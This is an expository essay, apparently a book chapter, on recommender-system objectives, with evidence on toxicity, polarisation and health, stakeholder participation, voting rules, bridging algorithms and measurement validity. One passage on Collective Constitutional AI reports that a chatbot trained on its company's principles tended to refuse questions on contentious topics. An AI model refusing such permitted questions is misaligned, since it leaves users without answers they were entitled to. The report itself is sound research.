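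The toxic content study of 2025 gives a further reason not to equate what people click with what they value. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts in future, and there were signs that they wanted more for a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests that they found it unpleasant. Profanity made no such difference, and people rated the profane post as more entertaining than a milder version. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, they kept the finding about curiosity in the abstract but removed any mention of welfare.

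There is also good evidence that personalised ranking finds things people choose to watch. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used viewing records from two million Netflix users to model how people pick from about 7,000 titles, then simulated replacements for the company's recommender system. In the simulations, viewing fell by 4% under an older method of personalisation, by 12% when everyone was recommended the most popular titles and by 16% when the recommendations were random. They also ran an experiment that changed which categories Netflix recommended, and the model's predictions of what people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with their actual choices.

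People watch recommended titles more mainly because the system matches titles to viewers. Zielnicki and colleagues compared the chance that someone watches a title recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. The general effect of being shown a title explained only 6.8% of the gap. Tastes that the targeted viewers already had explained 51.3%, and the other 41.9% arose because recommendations worked better on the people the system targeted. This matching is useful in a catalogue too large for anyone to read through.

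Several of the researchers work for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, but their claim is modest. They measured viewing and declined to put a precise value on what users gain. They note that viewing and variety are correlated with long-term satisfaction and with people keeping their subscriptions. In the two-selves model, keeping a subscription is better evidence of benefit than a long session, because the reflective self decides whether to come back. Even so, a renewal shows only that the service is worth more than nothing to the subscriber. Netflix also differs from a social feed because it licenses or commissions its films, which take too long to make for anyone to respond to the success of angry films by producing more the next day.

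### Whether engagement ranking changes political attitudes

Reading the engagement feed's tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side. However, Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt right after each tweet, so these feelings may not last until the next day.

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram looked for lasting changes. Guess and colleagues found that chronological feeds substantially reduced the time people spent on the platforms but had no significant effect on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Other experiments in the same collaboration reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that these did not change political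 attitudes either.

These results count strongly against the idea that a few weeks or months of engagement ranking makes the average user more partisan, but the experiments could miss two other effects. First, engagement ranking may do harm by changing what people post, as Facebook's own researchers feared it had with political parties. An experiment that changes the feed for only some people leaves politicians and publishers with the same incentives, so both groups would experience that harm and comparing them would not reveal it. Second, the algorithm may have shaped participants' views before the experiment, since they have usually spent years using it. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that switching the algorithm off cannot reveal this earlier influence.

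In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and off. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Participants who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on current issues. The researchers report that this group became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable.

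Turning the algorithm off did not produce an equal shift back. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* attributes this to people still following accounts they had started following while the algorithm was on, so it continued to influence their chronological feeds. This may also explain why the experiments on Meta's platforms, which only turned the algorithm off, found no effect.

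The shift on X was not polarisation in the usual sense. Participants' self-reported partisanship did not change, according to the university's summary, and Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that affective polarisation did not change either. People can change their minds about an issue without becoming more hostile to those who disagree. The experiment also cannot show that the engagement objective caused the shift, because it compared X's whole algorithmic feed with a chronological one, and the two differ in which accounts they draw on as well as in how they order posts. A platform with different users and content might move opinion in another direction or not at all.

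Ranking can affect hostility in at least some circumstances. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed how prominently X showed hostile partisan posts to 1,256 users for ten days. Their affective polarisation changed too. This shows that the posts have an effect when a ranking is built to target them, but it is weaker evidence about how much ordinary engagement ranking contributes. There is not yet direct support for the claim that engagement ranking has polarised the public, and only one good experiment supports the claim that one company's feed shifted opinions on particular issues.

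### Whether it damages health

Claims about mental health have the least direct evidence, because most studies compare using social media with not using it. They don't separate the effect of the ranking formula from that of everything else about a platform, including the people on it. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the main results. Giving up Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections improved people's well-being by 0.09 SD, and a similar experiment before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 SD. The arrival of Facebook at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. Facebook did not launch its News Feed until September 2006, so engagement ranking can hardly explain that last result.

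One experiment tested whether hostile content makes people more anxious or depressed, as seems likely. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit from some of 664 users. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. In a comparison group, hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen harmless content had no effect on mental health.

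The users who saw less toxicity also reported more loneliness, by 0.34 SD. The researchers suggest that hostile posts often come from people the user knows or sides with, so hiding them removes part of the user's social life. Consistent with this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. This is one trial with a surprising result, and it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Even so, it suggests that designers should not assume that removing content that looks unhealthy makes a feed healthier.

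Small average effects can also hide large ones in particular groups. Lerman accepts that the causal effect of social media on mental health is still disputed, but cites evidence that short-video platforms show more material about extreme dieting to users already at risk of eating disorders. A trial that recruits a few hundred ordinary users would include very few of these users. Milli and colleagues admitted only adults, and the Facebook study at American colleges covered students, so neither can establish the effects on thirteen-year-olds.

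### What legal findings establish

In March 2026 Meta and YouTube lost a case in Los Angeles over the design of their platforms, and that year the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over addictive design. The small effects in the experiments need not contradict these outcomes, because the researchers were answering a different question from the courts and regulators.

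A civil trial usually concerns what happened to a particular person. The plaintiff generally has to persuade the court that the company acted wrongfully and that this more probably than not helped to cause their injury. Suppose that a feed lowers the well-being of 20 teenagers in every 1,000 by a full standard deviation and raises that of the other 980 by 0.02 SD. The average effect is almost zero, so an experiment would show no effect, but any of the 20 could still have a just claim. A court can also be mistaken about what caused one person's illness, and a verdict for one plaintiff doesn't show how many others the product has harmed.

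Such a case may also depend on features other than the ranking formula. Autoplaying videos and endless feeds can lengthen a visit whichever posts the system selects. In the two-selves model, these features make it easier for the impulsive self to continue, and their effect depends on what the feed contains. A finding against a platform's design therefore does not show that the engagement objective caused the harm, or that replacing the objective while keeping these features would end the harm.

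The Commission's findings are based on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A company can breach that duty by failing to look into a serious risk, even if nobody has measured how much harm resulted. The company can reply to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a decision. Both kinds of legal action give anyone choosing an objective a reason to measure what happens to the users most at risk, not just the average user.

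## Deciding what the system is for and who decides

Someone who wants to replace engagement as a feed's objective has to decide what the feed should achieve before looking for a better measure. That means finding out whom the feed affects and what they want from it, then deciding whose view prevails when they want different things.

### Whom the system affects and what they want

Stray and colleagues (2022) use the word "stakeholders" for everyone a design choice affects. For a recommender system, they list users, people who produce content, the platform itself and non-users. Designers easily forget non-users, who leave no records in the system. In 2021, Stray and colleagues gave the example of a navigation app that sends drivers down quiet residential streets. The app may please every driver, but the residents who now live with the traffic may never have opened it, so feedback from drivers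 would not reveal the problem.

One way to build the list is to trace who a single decision affects. When a feed promotes a post, that can affect the reader, the author, anyone the post is about, the advertiser who pays to appear beside it, and other people if the reader acts on it. For each of them, the designer can note what they stand to gain or lose, whether they can leave, and whether the system records anything about them. Anyone who stands to lose, cannot leave and does not appear in the records needs somebody to speak for them.

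The list of stakeholders could grow indefinitely. Value-sensitive design considers indirect stakeholders as well as direct ones, and *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) cites critics who argue that this makes the exercise unmanageably large. A sensible point to stop is when additional stakeholders have no new wants and face no new kinds of harm.

The next step is to separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. Stray and colleagues compiled a list of values for recommender systems from earlier lists and refined it with about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies, universities and civil society groups. They note that ethicists often treat autonomy, doing good and justice as basic, whereas privacy, transparency and accountability seem to matter largely because they contribute to these. A designer can test a value by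 asking whether people would still want it if it led to nothing else.

The distinction between means and ends affects the formula, because if the designer enters a means as an end, the system will keep increasing it past the point where it helps. A feed rewarded for transparency might attach an explanation to every post until nobody reads them. People also disagree about which values are means and which are ends. Some value privacy in itself and others only as protection from harm, so the designer cannot make all of these decisions alone.

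Even a well-sorted list can contain conflicts. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if someone requests dieting videos, the platform can infer that they have an eating disorder, and research suggests the videos will make it worse. Respecting the person's choice and protecting their health lead to different feeds, and the answer depends partly on who has the right to decide.

### Leaving the decision to the operator or the user

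The company that runs a system usually decides by default. It notices a problem, defines it, trains a model to recognise it and adjusts the ranking. Spotify did this for fairness to musicians and, according to Stray and colleagues' 2021 paper, treats a playlist as fair if it contains songs by artists at different levels of popularity. Spotify has a reason to care about both artists and listeners, because it would lose its business if either left. It also knows its system well and can change it quickly.

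But it is the company's own definition. A musician might think fairness meant an equal chance for newcomers, or more attention to local music, and either would produce a different playlist. This problem can remain even when designers have good intentions. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes software for setting school start times in Boston. Policymakers and developers designed it to reduce racial disparities, but it overlooked values and constraints that mattered to the people affected. They objected, and the city never adopted the software.

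Letting each user decide avoids imposing one answer on everybody. A platform can offer controls within its own feed, or it can let people choose between ranking systems. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets users subscribe to feeds that other people have built. Someone who wants only posts about birds can subscribe to a feed of them without changing what anyone else sees.

Australia has made a simple version of this choice a legal right. *My Feed, My Way*, a press release from the Prime Minister of Australia on 8 September 2026, proposed that platforms ask all new and existing users whether they want their default feed to show personalised recommendations or only posts from the friends and creators they follow. Parliament passed the measure on 25 November as part of a wider Digital Duty of Care law. The law will take effect in 12 months, according to The Standard's *Australia parliament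 backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech*.

The notification matters because people seldom change settings. According to The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, the European Union required large platforms to offer an opt-out in 2023, but analysts say some made it hard to find. Most of the experts in the article thought it would have been even better to keep personalised recommendations off unless users asked for them, though they expected stronger opposition to this from the companies.

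Even a prominent choice may change little. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could. This might mean that most people like their feeds, or that they dislike the only alternative on offer, so the result reveals little about whether they would want a different kind of feed. Controls can also mislead users. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that controls that do nothing can make users more satisfied, while users may not notice large effects from controls that work.

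Letting users choose their own feeds works least well where one person's feed affects other people. Someone who switches to a feed of friends' posts still lives among voters who read the engagement-ranked feed, and politicians will keep writing for that feed as long as most people use it. Users also have preferences about what other people see, and individual settings cannot resolve disagreements about that. For example, someone who flags a post as false has already read it and is trying to change what everyone else reads.

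### Letting public authorities set requirements

A legislature can act for people who never chose the platform, and its members answer to voters. It usually sets limits and makes companies investigate their own effects, rather than writing an objective function. Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, reports that Australian platforms will have to submit a risk assessment at least once a year. They must also notify the regulator before making significant changes that could create new risks, including potentially addictive features. Breaches can cost up to 5% of global turnover or A\$109.2 million, whichever is greater.

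Governments can also set conditions for the systems they use themselves. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, examine a Canadian directive on automated decisions in public administration, in force since 2019. The directive requires departments to test data for unintended bias and monitor outcomes. They must also publish information on how effectively the system meets the objectives of the programme it serves, so they have to write those objectives down first.

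The researchers asked how far experts could check whether a system met such rules, and found many cases where experts would need new methods. Monitoring a specified metric is fairly easy, for example, but it is harder to decide what logs to keep now so that an unforeseen group can later show that the system treated it unfairly. Shen and colleagues warn that a requirement nobody can check will not protect anyone effectively.

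Legislators also face a dilemma over how precisely to define harm. The Australian opposition's communications spokesperson, quoted in ACS's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*, called the law vague and said it relied on "undefined concepts of harm". But a precise definition gives whoever writes it power over what people may say. An early draft would have let a minister define harmful content, but the government removed that clause, according to The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids*. Opponents still called the law a threat to free speech.

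### How a food charity's stakeholders built its rule

Another option is to ask a group that represents the people affected. In a citizens' assembly, for instance, organisers choose members partly by lot, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask them to reach a decision. The designer then has to turn the group's views into a formula, which is difficult. Lee and colleagues did this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries.

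The charity's dispatchers chose a recipient for each food donation by hand, and one dispatcher might handle more than a hundred donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to share the food more equitably by giving more to places with greater need. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so reaching poorer neighbourhoods could mean longer drives. Data could not settle how much extra driving greater equity was worth, because that was a question of values.

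The researchers recruited three members of the charity's staff and people from eight recipient organisations, six volunteer households and six donor organisations. Over a year, in sessions of about an hour, each participant built a model of their own views. Each model used eight facts about each possible delivery, including travel time, the poverty rate where the recipient's clients lived, and the number of weeks since the recipient had last received food.

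Participants first compared 40 to 50 random pairs of recipients and chose which should get the donation. Software then learned a weight for each fact:

$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i \cdot x$$

Here $x$ is the list of facts about a possible delivery, $\beta_i$ is the list of weights that best explain participant $i$'s choices, and $\mu_i(x)$ is the resulting score. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each fact. The 15 participants who completed every session answered another set of comparisons, saw where the learned model and their handwritten rule differed from each other or from those answers, and chose between the two. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

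The method of asking affected the answers. When comparing pairs, one member of staff thought about daily operations and gave a lot of weight to travel time, but her written rule favoured poverty and income. She chose the model learned from her comparisons as closer to what mattered in practice, although the written rule appealed to her as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking. A man from a recipient organisation chose his written rule, even though it predicted his answers only 76% of the time and his learned model did so 90% of the time, because he thought that policy should come from principles and not from separate cases. It is therefore unclear which model, if either, captured what each person valued.

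When a donation arrived, every participant's model ranked the eligible recipients. The software combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it and adds up the points. Nearly all participants wanted votes to depend on people's roles, and the average of their proposals gave staff 46% of the voting power, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each group divided its share equally among its members, so one member of staff had about five times as many votes as one recipient organisation and about eight times as many as one donor. Even the donors gave themselves little weight, because they are not involved after the food leaves their doors.

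A dispatcher still made the final decision, choosing from the twelve highest-scoring recipients. The twelve often included no stakeholder group's first choice, and several participants asked to see the groups' first choices as well.

To test the result, the researchers ran the software on 1,760 past donations.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of food going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
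| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance of a delivery | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

*WeBuildAI* found that its algorithm improved equity while slightly shortening drives. Both could improve because the dispatchers had partly been choosing recipients they happened to remember. But the simulation applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, which may have made the shorter drives look easier to achieve than they are. The researchers compared the algorithm only with the dispatchers and with random choice. A rule that staff had written on their own might have done equally well, so the comparison does not show that participation caused the gains in the table.

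The evidence that participation affected people's attitudes is more direct. Every participant said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer. Staff who had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives learned that volunteers' views varied. One volunteer's model gave most weight to travel time, while another's weighted recipients' needs equally. But openness could reduce trust. One volunteer found that staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because a group had made it, but she trusted the charity less.

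The people who eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them and that most knew nothing about how deliveries worked, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The participants were volunteers, and all but one were white. By the test suggested earlier, the people who eat the food stood to lose most and had the least opportunity to object. The researchers planned to include them in later work.

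### How a thousand Americans wrote principles for a chatbot

WeBuildAI took several hours of each person's time, which is practical for two dozen people but not for a country. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried a quicker method with many more participants. The work was a collaboration between the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. Anthropic already trained its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, and the researchers wanted to know whether the public could write one.

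They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which their survey company did not track. They excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI, because such people had produced poor data in a pilot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes and proposed 1,127 statements.

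The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. To find broad agreement, they had software sort participants into opinion groups according to their votes. It found two. Each statement received a score for what Polis calls group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g,s)$$

The software estimates the share of each group that would agree with a statement, then multiplies the shares to get the statement's score. If 95% of one group and 45% of the other agree, the score is 0.43. If 86% of both agree, it is 0.74. The researchers accepted statements from the highest score downwards until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the cut-off at about 0.72, so only the second of these examples would have passed. Some of the rejected statements might have passed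 under a different cut-off, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no true reference point for choosing one.

Their account is unusually open about how many such decisions the organisers made. The organisers wrote 21 opening statements to show participants what to do. They also discarded some ideas, including a proposal that the AI report illegal activity, because changing the principles could not put them into effect. That was reasonable given how the model worked, but it meant participants could only influence behaviour the company could already train.

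Finally, the researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to answer by putting the matter in a positive light, whereas the other model tended to refuse. The lower bias is welcome, but it does not show that participants got what they asked for, because they did not choose the test. Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that earlier research on models trained this way had not investigated whether they followed any particular principle.

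Neither project fully combined representative participants with deliberation. The food charity's participants thought at length about their answers, but they were a few volunteers. The chatbot's participants resembled the country more closely, but they mostly voted. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds similar variety across the field and criticises the field for lacking shared principles and accountability. An operator who can choose the participants, the opening statements and the cut-off still has a lot of influence over what "the public" decides.

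### Why combining views is a choice of values

An organiser who knows exactly how each person ranks the options still has to combine the rankings, and reasonable methods can produce different winners.

A platform could let its 100 users vote on a default feed. Option A ranks posts by engagement, option B puts friends first, and option C shows the newest posts first. Sixty users rank A over B over C, and the other forty rank B over C over A. The platform could hold a majority vote between each pair of options, or it could use the Borda rule, which gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third.

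| | A (engagement) | B (friends first) | C (newest first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| Points | 60 × 2 = 120 | 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = **140** | 40 × 1 = 40 |

Feed A beats each rival by 60 votes to 40, but feed B wins on points. Majority voting gives 60 people their favourite and leaves the other 40 with the feed they like least. The points rule gives everyone their first or second choice but overrules a clear majority. Nothing else about the votes shows which result is right. The points rule also assumes that the step from first to second place matters as much as the step from second to third, and nobody asked the users whether it does.

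B's victory depends on C being an option, even though every user prefers B to C. If the organiser removes C and gives one point for a first place, A wins by 60 to 40. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result without changing any votes. Voters can also influence it by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty who prefer A falsely rank B last, B's total falls to 80, C's rises to 100, and A wins with 120. A vote total, like any measure that people have a reason to raise, can stop reflecting what it was meant to measure.

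Majority voting can fail to produce a winner. Suppose that three people rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by a majority, so there is no winner.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that switching to a cleverer rule cannot remove all such problems. His theorem concerns rules that take everyone's rankings of three or more options and produce one consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. It shows that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

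- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

The points rule fails the second condition, as option C showed. Majority voting meets all three conditions, but its results can form a cycle, so it does not always produce a ranking.

The theorem shows that no voting rule based on rankings works for every possible set of rankings. It doesn't show that voting is meaningless or that only a dictator can be consistent, as people sometimes conclude. Real opinions may never form a circle. If the options lie along a single line, such as from less to more political content, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal point, majority voting produces a consistent order. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use ratings instead of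 rankings. Having people rate each option from 0 to 10 can therefore avoid the problem, but it requires assuming that one person's 7 means the same as another's.

A designer can choose a voting rule by asking which rule's failures would do the least harm, and should do so before seeing who wins under each. Lee and colleagues favoured the Borda rule because it is simple and holds up well when estimates of people's preferences contain errors. Most of their participants approved, but three found it hard to think of an alternative, so the approval is fairly weak evidence that participants would have chosen this rule over others.

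### Favouring what opposed groups both approve of

Bridging combines views by favouring whatever people from opposed groups both approve of. Group-aware consensus is one version. If each user in the feed vote approves of their top two options, B scores 1 because everyone in both groups approves of it, while A and C score 0 because each has no support in one group. Researchers have begun to test whole feeds that rank posts this way, but the best-known working example is used for a smaller task.

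Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, lets volunteers write short notes that correct a post on X or add context. Other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to the public only if it wins support from raters who usually disagree with each other. The software never asks about anyone's politics. It finds the main division among raters from how they have rated other notes, and in its basic form predicts each rating with this formula:

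$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings and $i_u$ reflects how generous rater $u$ is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on one side or the other of the main division, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal beyond its appeal to one side. The software fits these numbers to past ratings and publishes a note if $i_n$ is high enough.

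For example, suppose 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, the baseline is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and the two sides have positions of +1 and −1. Everyone on one side rates the first note 1, and everyone on the other rates it 0. If nine in ten of its raters come from the side that likes it, its average is 0.9. A second note averages 0.9 on both sides, so the two notes have the same plain average. The second note's $i_n$ is 0.4. In the formula, the first note's ratings are 0.5 plus or minus 0.5 depending on the rater's side, so its $i_n$ is 0 and one side cannot get it published just by sending more raters.

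Critics object that requiring agreement between groups can exclude the claims of minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the public constitution as a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. That is not quite accurate, because a majority drawn mainly from one opinion group could not have met the cut-off. But the objection applies to minorities too small or too scattered for the software to recognise as a group.

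Suppose blind people make up 2% of each opinion group and propose that a chatbot describe every image it shows. Half of the other participants agree, and the rest pass because it makes no difference to them. About 51% of each group agrees, so the statement scores 0.26 and fails, although nobody opposed it. A principle that harmed the same 2% could score 0.96 if everyone else agreed.

Similarly, if one side refuses to accept a fact, a note stating it may never appear, however good its sources are. Most proposed notes on X are never shown to the public, and accurate ones are most likely to go unpublished on the most divisive subjects.

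Defenders of bridging can reply that it decides what a system promotes without forbidding the rest. A post that appeals to one group can still reach that group, and a false post is still false if the note correcting it goes unpublished. Other rules also fail minorities. Engagement ranking gives a small group little influence unless it provokes a reaction. A large minority can lose every time under majority voting, whereas bridging lets it block what it strongly opposes.

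This reply works well for feeds, which have room for many posts, but it is less convincing for a constitution with 95 places, where a statement that misses the cut-off has no effect. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and giving those with higher scores more influence in training. That would help the blind participants a little, but their access to the chatbot would still depend on how many other people cared about it. A designer who thinks blind people are entitled to that access can make it a constraint instead of putting it to the vote. Contested facts need a different method, such as professional fact-checking, because agreement between opponents is evidence that a note seems fair to both sides but doesn't establish that it is true.

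## Turning a goal into measures and combining them

Once people agree on what a system is for, its designer still has to turn that goal into numbers. Software cannot choose between two posts using only the goal "the feed should leave people better informed". The designer has to define "informed", break it into parts, find something observable for each part, and check that the observations reflect that part. Only one post can come first in a feed, so the designer also has to combine the measures or decide which takes priority.

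### From a value to a number

A good first step is to ask why each thing people want from the system matters. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) builds a procedure for non-experts around this question. In its driving example, people want to avoid traffic and roadworks because they want a short trip, so "minimise time" replaces both goals. Avoiding tolls and saving fuel both matter because they reduce cost. Asking why stops the designer from rewarding a method instead of a result. A route planner rewarded for avoiding traffic might choose an empty road that takes twice as long.

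The designer then looks for a measurable outcome for each goal. Time and cost are easy to measure, and a passenger's rating can stand in for comfort. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration, a weaker measure because a car that brakes hard to avoid a cyclist scores worse than one that passes too close without braking. Where no measure exists, they advise breaking the goal into more concrete parts. "Better informed" might become knowing the week's main events, not believing false reports about them, and understanding why other people disagree. A short quiz could test the first two. The third is harder to test, but the designer could ask readers to state the other side's case and let people on that side judge it.

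The list of outcomes will usually be too long to measure in full. To shorten it, Shi and Knox draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An outcome counts as covered if the designer measures it, or if the chosen measures cover all its direct causes. If delay alone determines whether passengers miss their trains, measuring delay covers missed trains too. Given the diagram and the cost of each measurement, an algorithm can find the cheapest set that covers everything. But the diagram must be complete. If passengers also miss trains because the car drops them at the wrong entrance, the designer will think missed trains are covered when they are not. Shi and Knox assume that someone can determine the causes, which is hard for a social media feed.

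The last step is to find the weights by asking people to compare imaginary outcomes. Suppose a passenger values a minute of their time at between nothing and 80p. If they would pay £4 to arrive ten minutes sooner, a minute is worth at least 40p to them, and if they would not pay £6, it is worth less than 60p. Each question halves the remaining range, so six questions narrow it to about a penny. The method does the same with several weights at once, and the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of weights.

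The procedure never asks about anything that earlier answers have settled, so the answers cannot contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it can also hide mistakes. If a minute is really worth 30p to the passenger and they answer the £4 question wrongly, all their later answers will push the estimate down towards 40p, and nothing will show that it is too high. Repeating a few questions would help catch this. Shi and Knox report no trial with real people or a working system, so the procedure still needs testing.

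Companies tend to start from a complaint. Stray and colleagues found three stages in the cases they studied in 2021. In identification, staff notice something going wrong and name it, as they did with clickbait. In operationalisation, they build a way to recognise it, usually a model trained on examples that people have labelled. In adjustment, they change how much of it users see. They can do this by adding the measure to the ranking model's training objective, by preferring to launch versions that improve the measure, or by moving and removing individual items as the software builds each list.

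The same stages can serve a positive aim. Twitter once tried to measure "healthy conversation", and one version split it into shared attention, shared reality, variety and receptivity. FD Mediagroep, a Dutch news group, wanted its recommender system to draw on more of its articles, so it tracked coverage, the share of articles recommended to at least one reader. Coverage is easy to calculate, but it counts an article recommended to one person as much as one recommended to everybody.

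A designer who starts from a complaint knows that the problem is real, because somebody has already seen it. But this produces only a detector for one kind of bad post. The designer can get more from the three stages by first asking why the complaint matters. Readers who dislike clickbait may want accurate headlines, or they may want to stop wasting time, and these goals need different measures.

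### Testing whether a measure fits

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence and social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social science methods to software. These methods check a measure's reliability and construct validity. Reliability is whether it gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. Construct validity is how well it captures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. Bathroom scales that always read three kilograms too high are reliable, but their readings have a systematic error.

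Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Jacobs and Wallach also describe the British benefits system Universal Credit, which added up claimants' wages over a month starting from the date they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. The developers could have found the fault by moving the start date and checking whether the calculated income changed.

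Validity is harder to establish because no single test is enough. The table lists the main tests and applies them to a feed that uses the minutes readers spend on news articles to measure how well informed they are.

| Test | Question | Minutes spent on news |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It leaves out whether readers understood anything |
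| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other good measures of the construct? | Compare it with scores on a news quiz |
| Discriminant validity | Does it really track something else? | It may mostly reflect how much free time people have |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict what the construct should affect? | Check whether people who read more news spot more false claims a month later |

Jacobs and Wallach add that designers should consider what happens when people use the measure. A measure can pass every test on past data and still fail once a system optimises it.

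Convergent validity, the agreement between measures of the same thing, can mislead. COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, counts a person as reoffending if police arrest them again within two years. This includes mistaken arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. COMPAS would probably agree well with other tools that use arrests, but only because they share this fault. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a measure is valid unless the other measure has itself been tested or goes wrong for different reasons.

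### When a health algorithm used cost in place of need

Many American health systems give extra help to patients with complex health problems, and they use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm. An excerpt from the paper in a university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* by Stoyanovich and Wood, includes an industry estimate that health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

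The software gave each patient a risk score based on how much it predicted their care would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients because they have less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score and had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

Suppose two patients are equally ill. One has good insurance and a doctor nearby, and their care costs $10,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and their care costs $6,000. Software that offers help to everyone with predicted costs above $8,000 will select the patient who already gets more care. More accurate predictions would not solve this, because those are the patients' actual costs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* makes the same point about the real case, in which models predicted costs equally well for Black and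 white patients.

Tests of validity could have exposed the fault. Cost fails the test of content validity because it reflects access as well as illness. In Shi and Knox's causal diagrams, illness and access both cause cost, so measuring cost cannot cover illness, although measuring both illness and access could cover cost. Cost fails on discriminant validity because Black patients made up only about 18% of those the software selected, whereas Jacobs and Wallach say that known differences in health might suggest the opposite pattern. It fails on predictive validity because patients with equal scores were not equally healthy.

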